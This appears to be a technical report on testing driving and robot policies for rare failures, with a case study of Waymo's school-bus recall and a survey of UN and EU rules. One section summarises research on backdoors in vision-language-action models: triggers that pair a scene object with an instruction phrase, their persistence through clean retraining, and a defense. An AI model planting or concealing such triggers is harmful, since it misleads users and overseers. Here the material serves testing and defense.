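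These algorithms work with almost any simulator, but they have to search over whole runs at once. If another driver can do ten different things at each of 20 moments, there are 10^20 possible runs. A search can also get stuck at a scene where every small change raises the score, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes moving to a scene with a worse score.

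Adaptive stress testing builds a scene moment by moment and searches for the most likely failure. It can use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. At each moment the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up, and its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each (0.001 together) score higher than a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The result depends on how realistic the probabilities of pedestrians' and drivers' actions are.

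Gradient-based methods calculate how the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then change all the parameters together:

> x ← x − η ∇c(x)

Here x might contain the positions of every nearby car at every moment, and η is the step size. One calculation gives the direction in which to move hundreds of positions, while a black-box method would have to try many of them separately. But the simulator, and often the policy, must be differentiable, so Corso and colleagues treat this as an option only when the system is not a black box. The method also works poorly when the score changes in jumps. If the policy either detects the stop arm or misses it, moving a truck by a centimeter usually won't change the score.

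In learned adversarial traffic, a neural network controls the other vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a network choose the acceleration or lane change of the eight nearest vehicles every tenth of a second, and rewarded it only when the tested car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost every moment of driving was harmless and gave the network no information about crashes. After the team discarded the harmless moments, 99.3% of all steps, and trained on the rest, the network learned to cause crashes, in one case by surrounding the car with three vehicles.

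*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs each scene twice. In the first run, the car drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The method then picks a dangerous but physically plausible path for a nearby vehicle and reruns the scene with that path, while an image generator turns the simulated traffic into realistic camera images. Industry practitioners who discussed this kind of method for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing, worried about its complexity but were interested in the image generation.

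Many searches keep returning slight variations of the same failure. Quality-diversity search keeps the worst scene it finds in each of many categories, such as each combination of lighting and object position, so the results show how many kinds of scene bring the behavior back. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies this method to VLAs.

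### Edited images and generated video

A tester who has no simulator for a scene can edit real images instead. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictive Red Teaming* to predict which changes to a robot's surroundings would make it fail. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures.) For each change, such as different lighting or a higher table, they used an image editor to alter 100 images from the start of recorded runs. A vision-language model discarded edits that didn't match the request.

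The policy then processed each edited image, and the team compared its internal activity with its activity on ordinary images. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the image counted as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is

> 1 − share of edited images that count as anomalies

The team set the threshold so that this formula gave the policy's known success rate on unedited images.

They tested the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, using two grasping policies and twelve changes. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Changing the table height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more. They then recorded about 100 new demonstrations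 under each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. After further training, success rates in those conditions were two to seven times as high.

For a removed behavior, this method is mainly useful for deciding where to test. It uses only the first image and never runs the policy in the edited scene. It predicts failure of any kind, and a robot could still close its gripper on nothing in a scene that looks familiar. The edits also changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and an edited image cannot show that an object has become heavier. People also have to choose the list of changes in advance.

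The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, went further and ran the policy in the edited scene. They trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate four camera views from a starting image and the robot's planned movements. An image editor added objects to a real starting image, and the policy then controlled the robot in the generated video for eight seconds.

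To look for unsafe behavior, the team generated test cases that each paired a scene with an instruction, and a language model kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, the safe action had to depend on both the image and the instruction, and the case had to include some ambiguity, such as two bottles when the instruction mentions only "the bottle". The team left out cases where the instruction alone shows that the action is unsafe, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

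In one generated video, a robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviors.

This confirms that a search in generated video can find real failures without putting anyone at risk during the search. But the study only gives examples. It doesn't report what fraction of predicted failures proved real, or measure how many real failures the video model missed. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so some predicted failures are probably false alarms. An eight-second run is also too short to show many behaviors.

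### From one failure to a rate

Suppose a policy passes a stopped school bus in one of every 100,000 encounters, and a tester wants to estimate this rate with a relative error of 10%. If a share q of the runs fails and every failure counts equally, the relative error after N runs is

> √((1 − q) / (qN))

For a relative error of 0.1, the tester needs N = 100(1 − q)/q. With ordinary scenes, q is 0.00001, so N is about 10 million.

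Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing scenes from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for this:

> estimated rate = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

Here p(x) is the probability of scene x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. Suppose one run in ten fails under the proposal, and every failing scene is 10,000 times as likely under the proposal as in ordinary traffic, so each has a weight of 0.0001. The tester then needs only 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900 runs. About 90 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic is about 90 × 0.0001/900, or one in 100,000.

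Such a good proposal is hard to find. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which starts with ordinary traffic, runs a batch of scenes, and shifts the proposal toward the most dangerous few percent. After many rounds, it draws a final batch and applies the weights. On a simulated highway with five other cars, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For one event with a rate of roughly one or two in 100,000, the standard error after 100,000 runs fell from 1.4 to 0.9 per 100,000. Ordinary sampling would have needed about two and a half times as many runs for the same precision, a useful gain but far from the ideal case.

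Feng and colleagues achieved much larger gains by training the other vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at selected moments, with a known probability. In one highway simulation, they needed 91,000 tests on average to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to its sensor data. There, 156 and 117 tests were enough, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic.

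The number of tests needed doesn't fall in proportion to the rise in failures. Crashes in Feng and colleagues' simulation were about 20,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, so it took roughly 290 of them to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted crashes would give. The estimate also depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If that model makes late stop arms ten times too rare, the estimated rate of failures they cause will be ten times too low.

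### A confident estimate that is far too low

A proposal can miss an entire type of failure without any warning in the results. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case, which the school bus can illustrate.

Suppose the only parameter is when the stop arm extends, and this follows a bell curve. The policy passes the bus if the arm extends at least 4 standard deviations later than average, or at least 3.5 standard deviations earlier. Late arms cause about 3 failures per 100,000 encounters and early arms about 23, for a total of 26.

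A search finds a late-arm failure first, and the tester centers the proposal distribution there. After 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is about 3 per 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 2%, but the true rate is eight times as high. The estimate misses early-arm failures because producing one would require a value 7.5 standard deviations from the proposal's center, which practically never happens. Corso and colleagues note that very large importance weights can reveal a bad proposal, but here they appear only if an early-arm scene is sampled.

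Feng and colleagues underestimated the crash rate when they used adversarial traffic produced by one version of their training method. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, though importance sampling is meant to avoid the need for so many tests.

Drawing some scenes from ordinary traffic provides partial protection. If half of the 10,000 runs in the example use ordinary scenes, they have about a 69% chance of including at least one early-arm failure. As a stronger safeguard, Arief and colleagues propose training a classifier to mark out a region of scenes that contains every failure, then estimating the probability of that region, which is an upper bound on the failure rate. This works only if a policy that fails in one scene also fails in every more extreme scene. That may be true of how closely another car cuts in, but a policy can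 easily miss a stop arm in low sun and notice it again after sunset.

### Implausible scenes and simulator errors

A common objection is that the scenes may never occur on a real road. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the simulated drivers close to models trained on recordings of human drivers. Even so, the search boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Testers can also penalize improbable scenes or scenes in which other vehicles break traffic law. But such limits can exclude real dangers, since human drivers sometimes speed near school buses.

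Some scenes are plausible but leave the policy no good option. If a truck hits the car from behind and pushes it past the bus, the scene shows nothing about whether retraining worked. Running a careful reference driver through the same scene helps identify such cases. If the reference driver also ends up past the bus, the scene shouldn't count against the policy.

Simulator errors are a bigger problem for a search than for random sampling. Suppose the simulator fails to draw the school bus's stop arm in one scene out of 1,000. In random runs, this causes an occasional false alarm. But a search looks for scenes where the policy drives past the bus, so it may soon propose almost only scenes where the arm is missing. It could then use up its budget on this error and never find a real failure.

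A tester should therefore inspect the images from each reported failure, repeat the scene in another simulator if possible, and stage the most important failures on a track. Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian tests suggest that failures found by a search are good candidates for limited track time, even if some prove to be false alarms.

### Behavior that needs a rare trigger

A behavior can be hard to find if it appears only with a particular trigger, such as an unusual object in view. An attacker can train such a behavior, called a backdoor, into a model. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of backdoor in OpenVLA. The backdoored models succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs without the trigger, depending on the kind of task, and in none with it. One of the backdoors also survives further training on clean data, so retraining may not remove it.

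Ordinary rollouts will almost never reveal a behavior that depends on a rare trigger. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that combine an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. If each part occurs by chance in one run out of 10,000, independently of the other, both occur together in one run out of 100 million. A tester would then need about 300 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

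A search may also miss a trigger that combines an object with a phrase in the instruction, because it relies on near misses. If the robot behaves normally when only one of the two is present, the score doesn't indicate that adding the other would change anything. And if the search varies lighting and object positions but never the wording of the instruction, it can't produce the trigger however long it runs.

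These backdoor results show that a policy can have an excellent test record and still contain a behavior that appears reliably under the right conditions. Attackers design backdoors to stay hidden, so the results don't show that ordinary retraining leaves hidden triggers behind, but something similar could happen by accident. If all the retraining examples show buses in dry weather, the policy might keep the old behavior when a stop arm is partly covered in snow, and a search that doesn't vary snow cover would miss it.

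Access to the model's internal activity can help once a trigger appears. Fu and colleagues' defense checks whether that activity looks abnormal, finds a small part of the image that seems responsible, and paints over it before the robot acts. Against one of the two backdoors, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% on average and barely changed the robot's success rate on normal runs. The defense is designed for small, visible triggers, and Fu and colleagues don't promise recovery from a trigger that affects the whole image or is part of an object the robot needs for its task. It also responds to triggers while the robot is operating, so it doesn't give a tester a list of them beforehand.

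### What an unsuccessful search shows

An unsuccessful search shows that a particular method, with a particular budget, found no failure in the scenes it could create. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the behavior remains somewhere in the scene space. An unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 17% if the search would find a remaining behavior 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would find one 20% of the time.

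A tester can't use the number of search runs in the zero-event bound, because the search doesn't draw scenes in proportion to how often they occur. Importance weights don't solve this. If the scenes are independent draws from a fixed proposal and no scene has a weight above W, then N clean runs limit the rate to about 3W/N at 95% confidence. But the weights average 1 over the proposal, so W is at least 1, and the bound is never better than the one from N ordinary runs. To improve on it, the tester would have to know which scenes could still cause a failure, which is what the search was meant to find out. It makes sense to reserve part of the budget for ordinary random scenes, which can support a bound, and use the rest for the search.

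Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the search has explored the scene space, for example by the largest gap between tested scenes. They help identify neglected regions, but high coverage is rarely achievable. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, and a million runs cover at most 0.01% of them. Coverage measures also leave out anything that isn't a parameter, such as snow on the stop arm.

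### Starting from old failures

The old policy's known failures, already rebuilt in the simulator for the positive control, are a good place to start the search. If the new policy stops correctly in one of them, the search continues with small changes to that scene's speed, timing, light and traffic.

Testers shouldn't spend the whole search budget on these starting points, because engineers have often trained on the same encounters and the new policy is probably at its best near them. *RiskStage* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It created dangerous variants of recorded drives and trained three driving models on different mixtures of original and dangerous scenes. All three had the fewest open-loop collisions on new dangerous variants when trained only on dangerous scenes, but their closed-loop scores on ten scenarios were highest when dangerous scenes made up a quarter or half of the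 mixture. Some searches should therefore start from random scenes, and others from failures that the tester withheld from the engineers.

The tester should also run the search on the old policy, with the same simulator, score, scene parameters and budget. It has to start from scenes where the old policy behaved correctly, since otherwise the search would succeed on its first run. If 18 of 20 searches find the behavior in the old policy and none of 20 find it in the new one, the search works and retraining has made the behavior harder to find. But the old policy may have failed in many scenes and the new one in only a few, and a search that easily finds common failures may still miss rare ones.

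Versions saved during retraining allow a harder check, because the behavior usually becomes rarer as training proceeds. Suppose random sampling shows that one of these versions still passes the bus in 0.1% of simulated encounters. The tester can measure how often the search finds the behavior in that version and compare this with random sampling, which would find at least one failure in 2,000 runs about 86% of the time. If a search with 2,000 runs succeeds no more often than that, it adds little to random testing for failures of this kind.

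## What happens when a software fix for a driving behavior reaches the road?

Once a fix is released, cars encounter real buses, drivers and other conditions that the earlier tests left out, so violations can appear that those tests missed. But comparing the number of violations before and after a fix doesn't show how well it worked, because the number also depends on how many school buses the cars met and how many violations someone recorded, and the later violations may have had a different cause. Waymo's school-bus recall shows all of these problems. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to review the fix because most of the incidents it had identified followed the update.

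### From the August release to the recall

Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus was still signalling. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

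A phone video from the Atlanta area, also from September, showed a Waymo approaching a school bus from the side and stopping. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible.

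In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and identified the fault. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The rollout ran from November 5 to November 17. On the day it began, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that it had made "certain software updates". Updated cars are supposed to stay stopped for a signalling bus even if they seem to be blocking another vehicle.

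Cameras on Austin's school buses record cars that pass an extended stop arm. By November 20, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In a memo that day, the district's lawyer counted five violations since Waymo's letter and demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, quotes the memo. Government Technology quotes a letter in which the district described one recording, where a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

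The five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars were still waiting for the update until November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14. A violation on December 1, at a bus loading students, is stronger evidence, since every affected car had the update by then. The district told Reuters, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the violation "indicates that those programming changes did not resolve the issue".

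Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The recall didn't change the cars, because they had all received the new software in November. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

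### A car that stopped and asked for help

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo without passengers came toward a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to remote assistance agents, who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.

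The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, after the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week. One of them, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The January 12 case is hard to test because the car's own software did stop. A simulation of the policy alone would show the car stopping, and what it did next would depend on the answer the tester supplied in place of the remote agent's. Suppose the cars request help in 20% of their encounters with stopped buses, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those requests. Even if the policy never made a mistake, the service would pass a stopped bus in 0.2% of encounters. A claim about the service therefore needs tests that include the remote agents, with the images and time they have in practice.

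### NHTSA opens a recall query

A recall query is an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA opened query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, for 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and closed its earlier evaluation. The agency will assess the remedy and determine what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one doesn't mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

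In its opening document, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of them occurred after November 17, 2025. It keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

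The published counts don't account for NHTSA's majority of incidents after the fix. At least 14 of Austin's 23 violations happened before Waymo's letter of November 5, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations, which the news reports don't date. If NHTSA counted the 14 in Austin, it must also know of at least 15 incidents after the fix, but the public accounts describe only a handful. The others may have happened later or in other cities, or NHTSA may have learned of them from Waymo's records, which it had requested.

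### What is public about the testing

Waymo's recall report describes the testing of the fix only as "successful validation". It doesn't give the number of test scenes, the results, or how much of the testing took place in simulation, on a track or in traffic. The first installation came six days after the decision to release the fix, but the report doesn't give the date validation began.

On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to the behavior, including the measures used and the findings. It also asked about the role of remote assistance, more than a month before the agent's January 12 mistake.

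Some tests with real buses took place after every car had the fix. In early December, the Austin district provided a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo also said it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The public accounts don't include the results.

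### Why violations might have continued

The fix may have been incomplete, and cars may still sometimes move off to avoid blocking another vehicle. The public record is not enough to confirm this or rule it out. None of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came after the rollout, but Waymo classified the citations itself and filed the report only three weeks after the rollout ended.

Different faults can cause the same visible behavior. Waymo's engineers found the August fault while studying "increased rates" of passing, which suggests that the cars had already been passing some buses for other reasons. In Waymo's account of the Atlanta incident, the signals weren't visible, and changing how the car yields wouldn't fix that. The November release also included other improvements to behavior around school buses, so Waymo evidently saw more than one thing to improve.

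Remote assistance is the only cause with a documented case after the fix. It probably doesn't explain every incident, but the share of incidents in which an agent gave a wrong answer isn't public.

More driving would produce more violations even at the same rate per encounter. A larger number of cars is unlikely to be the reason here, because the query covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the recall did. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that this is nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, so much of any growth in the fleet may lie outside the query. But each car may be driving more, or driving more often at school hours.

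Finally, people may have become better at finding violations. The first known case came from Waymo's monitoring, and most of the Austin cases came from bus cameras. After the Atlanta video, school staff had a reason to look for Waymos in their footage, and NHTSA's questions gave Waymo a reason to search its own logs. No published figure shows how many violations went unnoticed before or after the fix.

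More driving and better detection could explain a high count, but the later violations still happened. If the target behavior is passing a signalling school bus, the January 12 case alone disproves the claim that Waymo's updated cars no longer did it. It is still unclear how much rarer the fix made the behavior.

### Why the counts can't settle it

The number of recorded violations is a product of three things:

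> recorded violations = encounters × violation rate × share of violations recorded

Suppose a city records 20 violations before a fix and 30 after it. All of the following invented cases fit those counts.

| What happened | Encounters, before and after | Violation rate | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix did nothing, and the cars met more buses | 20,000 and 30,000 | 0.2% and 0.2% | 50% and 50% |
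| The fix halved the rate, and the cars met three times as many buses | 20,000 and 60,000 | 0.2% and 0.1% | 50% and 50% |
| The fix halved the rate, and cameras caught every violation | 20,000 and 30,000 | 0.2% and 0.1% | 50% and 100% |
| The update made the behavior more common | 20,000 and 20,000 | 0.2% and 0.3% | 50% and 50% |

Knowing the number of encounters would be enough to distinguish most of these cases. Telling the first from the third also requires an estimate of how many violations went unrecorded, which Waymo could get by checking a random sample of encounters in its own logs. Even an accurate rate of violations per encounter wouldn't show what caused them. Someone has to examine the individual incidents to tell an incomplete fix from a remote agent's mistake.

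NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is equally ambiguous, because the two periods differ in length. Austin had about 13 school weeks between the start of term and November 17, 2025, and roughly 34 between then and the opening of the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 72% of violations would have come after the fix. If only 55% did, the weekly rate fell by about half. But if NHTSA's list of incidents ends in late January 2026, the later period has only about six school weeks, and any majority would mean that the weekly rate at least doubled.

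Austin's counts are a little more informative because they come from one city and one camera program. The district documented 19 violations in the roughly 13 school weeks up to November 20 and four in the roughly six that followed, a drop from about 1.5 a week to 0.7. With so few cases, a split at least this favorable would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the weekly rate hadn't changed. The fix may well have helped, but these counts are weak evidence that it did, and the number of buses the cars met each week is unknown.

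A gradual rollout offers a better comparison if the company chooses at random which cars get the update first. Both versions then drive in the same weeks, past the same buses and cameras, so changes in traffic or detection affect both groups alike. Waymo installed its fix gradually, but its recall report doesn't describe such a comparison. Twelve citations in seven weeks is about three in the 12 days of the rollout, which is too few to compare the groups. The company would have had to use more frequent events from its logs, such as cars starting to move and then stopping again.

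### What "no citations since March" supports

Waymo has received no citations for the fault since March, which is the best public evidence that its cars have improved. In autumn 2025, it received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 30 in the roughly 19 school weeks from April to early November 2026, so zero is far too low to be luck. If the cars still meet thousands of school buses a week, as Waymo's safety chief described in January, the rate of citations per encounter must now be very low.

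But this doesn't show that the November fix worked. Citations evidently continued for months after it, so whatever stopped them came later. The cause could have been newer software, better instructions for remote agents, a change in where the cars drive at school hours, or a change in how often officials issue citations. The claim is also Waymo's own, and citations undercount violations, as the first known case shows. If a car illegally passes a bus that has no camera, there will usually be no record outside the company.

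### Other fixes and temporary restrictions

NHTSA had used a recall query for driving software before. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, were paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened query RQ24009, citing crashes of updated cars and its own early tests of such cars. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily reverse it, so a count of exposures for such a fix should include only trips on which the remedy was active. NHTSA's tests don't have this problem, because the tester knows the settings and the number of trials.

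Waymo has handled other faults more cautiously than the school-bus one. In a 2026 recall over freeway driving, it restricted freeway trips while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25, according to its report to NHTSA. For another fault, in which cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing the full remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice.

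Restrictions like these protect people by keeping the cars out of situations where the behavior could occur, so a clean record during the restriction isn't evidence that the software has improved. If Waymo had met Austin's demand to stay off the roads at school hours, violations would have become rare at once, but the company would have needed another way to test the fix, such as closed-course trials with borrowed buses.

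### What real-world trials catch, and what they cost

Real-world trials include parts of the system that a simulator may leave out because nobody thought they mattered. Few testers would have included a mistake by an agent in Michigan in a simulation of how a car yields. Similarly, a simulation could have caught the August fault only if someone had included long waits at school buses in the tests for a change to how the software predicts other road users.

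Physical buses also differ in ways that are hard to render correctly. Their lamps vary in brightness, position and flash pattern, and a camera may capture a flashing lamp while it is dark. Testing with seven buses from different manufacturers in a parking lot can expose such a problem in an afternoon. But a parking lot has no cross traffic, no driveway half blocked by the bus, and no line of other cars driving past illegally. Even if the two cars had made 20 approaches to each bus, the 140 runs would have covered only seven buses.

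Trials in ordinary traffic include all of this, but a failure there can hurt someone. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault, but the student in Austin's recording was still in the road when the car passed. A safety driver can reduce the danger by braking, but then the tester doesn't learn whether the car would have stopped on its own. Staged trials are safer but slow and expensive, as Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian tests showed.

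The other obstacle is that the behavior is rare. Before the fix, Austin's cameras recorded about three violations every two weeks across the city. A handful of test cars could drive there for months without showing the behavior, even with the old software. The full fleet collects encounters much faster, but only after release. The first known case was on September 22, the rollout ended eight weeks later, and the cars received most of the 12 citations in that time.

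Nobody can repeat a road incident exactly, either, because the traffic will be different and other drivers won't make the same choices. But a tester can use the car's logs to rebuild the encounter of January 12 in simulation, changing only the agent's answer, from "No" to "Yes". If the simulated car stays until the stop arms fold away, the wrong answer probably caused the real car to drive off. If the simulated car still drives off, the software has a fault of its own.

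## How do regulators and safety cases combine the different kinds of test?

Official frameworks require the manufacturer to explain how its simulation, track and road test results together support a claim about safety, and an authority or assessor then checks the explanation. They have no formula for combining the results. EU and UN rules now require this kind of explanation and check for automated driving. Neither set of rules requires proof that one particular fault has gone, but a developer can use the same structure to argue that it has.

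### The UN's multi-pillar method

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the world forum for vehicle rules, calls its approach the multi-pillar method. The pillars are simulation, track tests, tests in traffic, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of cars in use. Each is meant to make up for a weakness in the others. Simulation covers many scenes, track tests try the physical car in a chosen few, and traffic adds situations that nobody scripted. An auditor can ask how the company chose its scenes, and monitoring is meant to catch problems that the other four pillars missed.

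On June 24, 2026, the forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical core. The texts differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

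Both texts require a safety management system, tests of all three kinds, a documented safety case and reporting after release. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft that went to the vote set no numerical thresholds, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For instance, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", without giving a number of trials or a confidence level.

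Much therefore depends on interpretation, and the official guidance isn't finished. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one proposed passage would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, with no method presumed better. China is going further by adding uniform test scenarios to the multi-pillar method in its own mandatory standard, Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports. Uniform scenarios make companies' results easier to compare, but companies can also train on them.

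### What the EU requires of a simulator

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, the official approval that a vehicle type needs before sale. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also run or witness physical tests, including a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and an obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves. The authority picks the speeds, positions and other test parameters, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test.

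The list of tests specifies scenarios but not how many times to run each one. A single clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so these tests can catch a car that usually fails but not one that fails only rarely.

A manufacturer that relies on simulation must document the simulation's credibility in a "simulation handbook", which covers software versions, calibration data, staff training and the models' known limits. The manufacturer compares simulated and physical results on measures such as the detection rate, the car's speed over time or the moment it begins to brake. It then estimates how far the simulated results could be off and adds a safety margin. The authority may test the whole simulation tool against physical runs.

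These demands are sensible and would probably expose some of the faults described earlier, such as wrong camera positions or a slope missing from the simulated track. But the manufacturer sets the required level of agreement itself, though it must justify its choice, and it doesn't have to recreate known real failures. A simulator could match a car's braking in a hundred ordinary scenes and never produce the glare that hides a stop arm. The regulation does require a "sensitivity analysis", but this measures how much the simulator's output changes when its inputs change, not the share of real failures it reproduces.

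The regulation also defines open-loop testing differently from this report. Its example is a system interacting with recorded traffic, so a log-replay simulator might count as open-loop even though the tested car moves freely. Readers of official test reports should check which definition applies.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the argument as a structured account of why the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claim.

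For the school bus, the claim might be that updated cars in Austin pass fewer than one in 1,000 signalling buses. This claim depends on smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence: the simulator reproduces most of the old failures, the new policy stops in simulation, it also stops for physical buses, remote agents answer the car's questions correctly, and the logs would reveal a violation. Listing them separately makes a gap easier to see. A company with excellent simulations but no evidence about its remote agents would be missing evidence for the step where the January 12 failure occurred.

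UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address and leaves the pass marks to the developer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen because a bad value would show that a claim in the case is false. Waymo published its own approach in 2023. Its top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and it separates hazards arising from the vehicle's design, its driving behavior and its operation in service. An agent's wrong answer would probably belong to the last group.

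The developer writes the argument and may select evidence that favors it. Independent assessment reduces this risk, as does writing down before testing which results would defeat the claim.

### Does anyone require proof that one defect has gone?

None of these frameworks does, but the EU rules come nearest, with three requirements. The car must obey traffic law. The manufacturer must show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that risk is no higher than with manual driving. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in a yearly report that newly discovered significant safety issues "have been adequately addressed and how".

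The second requirement could produce a separate pass mark for stopped school buses if a manufacturer and an authority treated them as a scenario. But that mark would be based on a comparison with human drivers, and five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus on January 12. The third requirement concerns individual faults, but it does not define "adequately" by a maximum rate, a confidence level or a control test on the old software. A company could satisfy it with a strong statistical test or, if the authority is lenient, with a description of the code change.

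The EU's reporting rules would still have been useful in the Waymo case. The car must record the software version and each request to a remote operator, along with each reply. A manufacturer that changes the system to fix a significant new safety issue must report the change within a month. But the regular reports give occurrences per hour or per kilometer, so a regulator who wanted violations per school bus encountered would have to ask separately for the number of encounters.

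### Approval first or review afterwards

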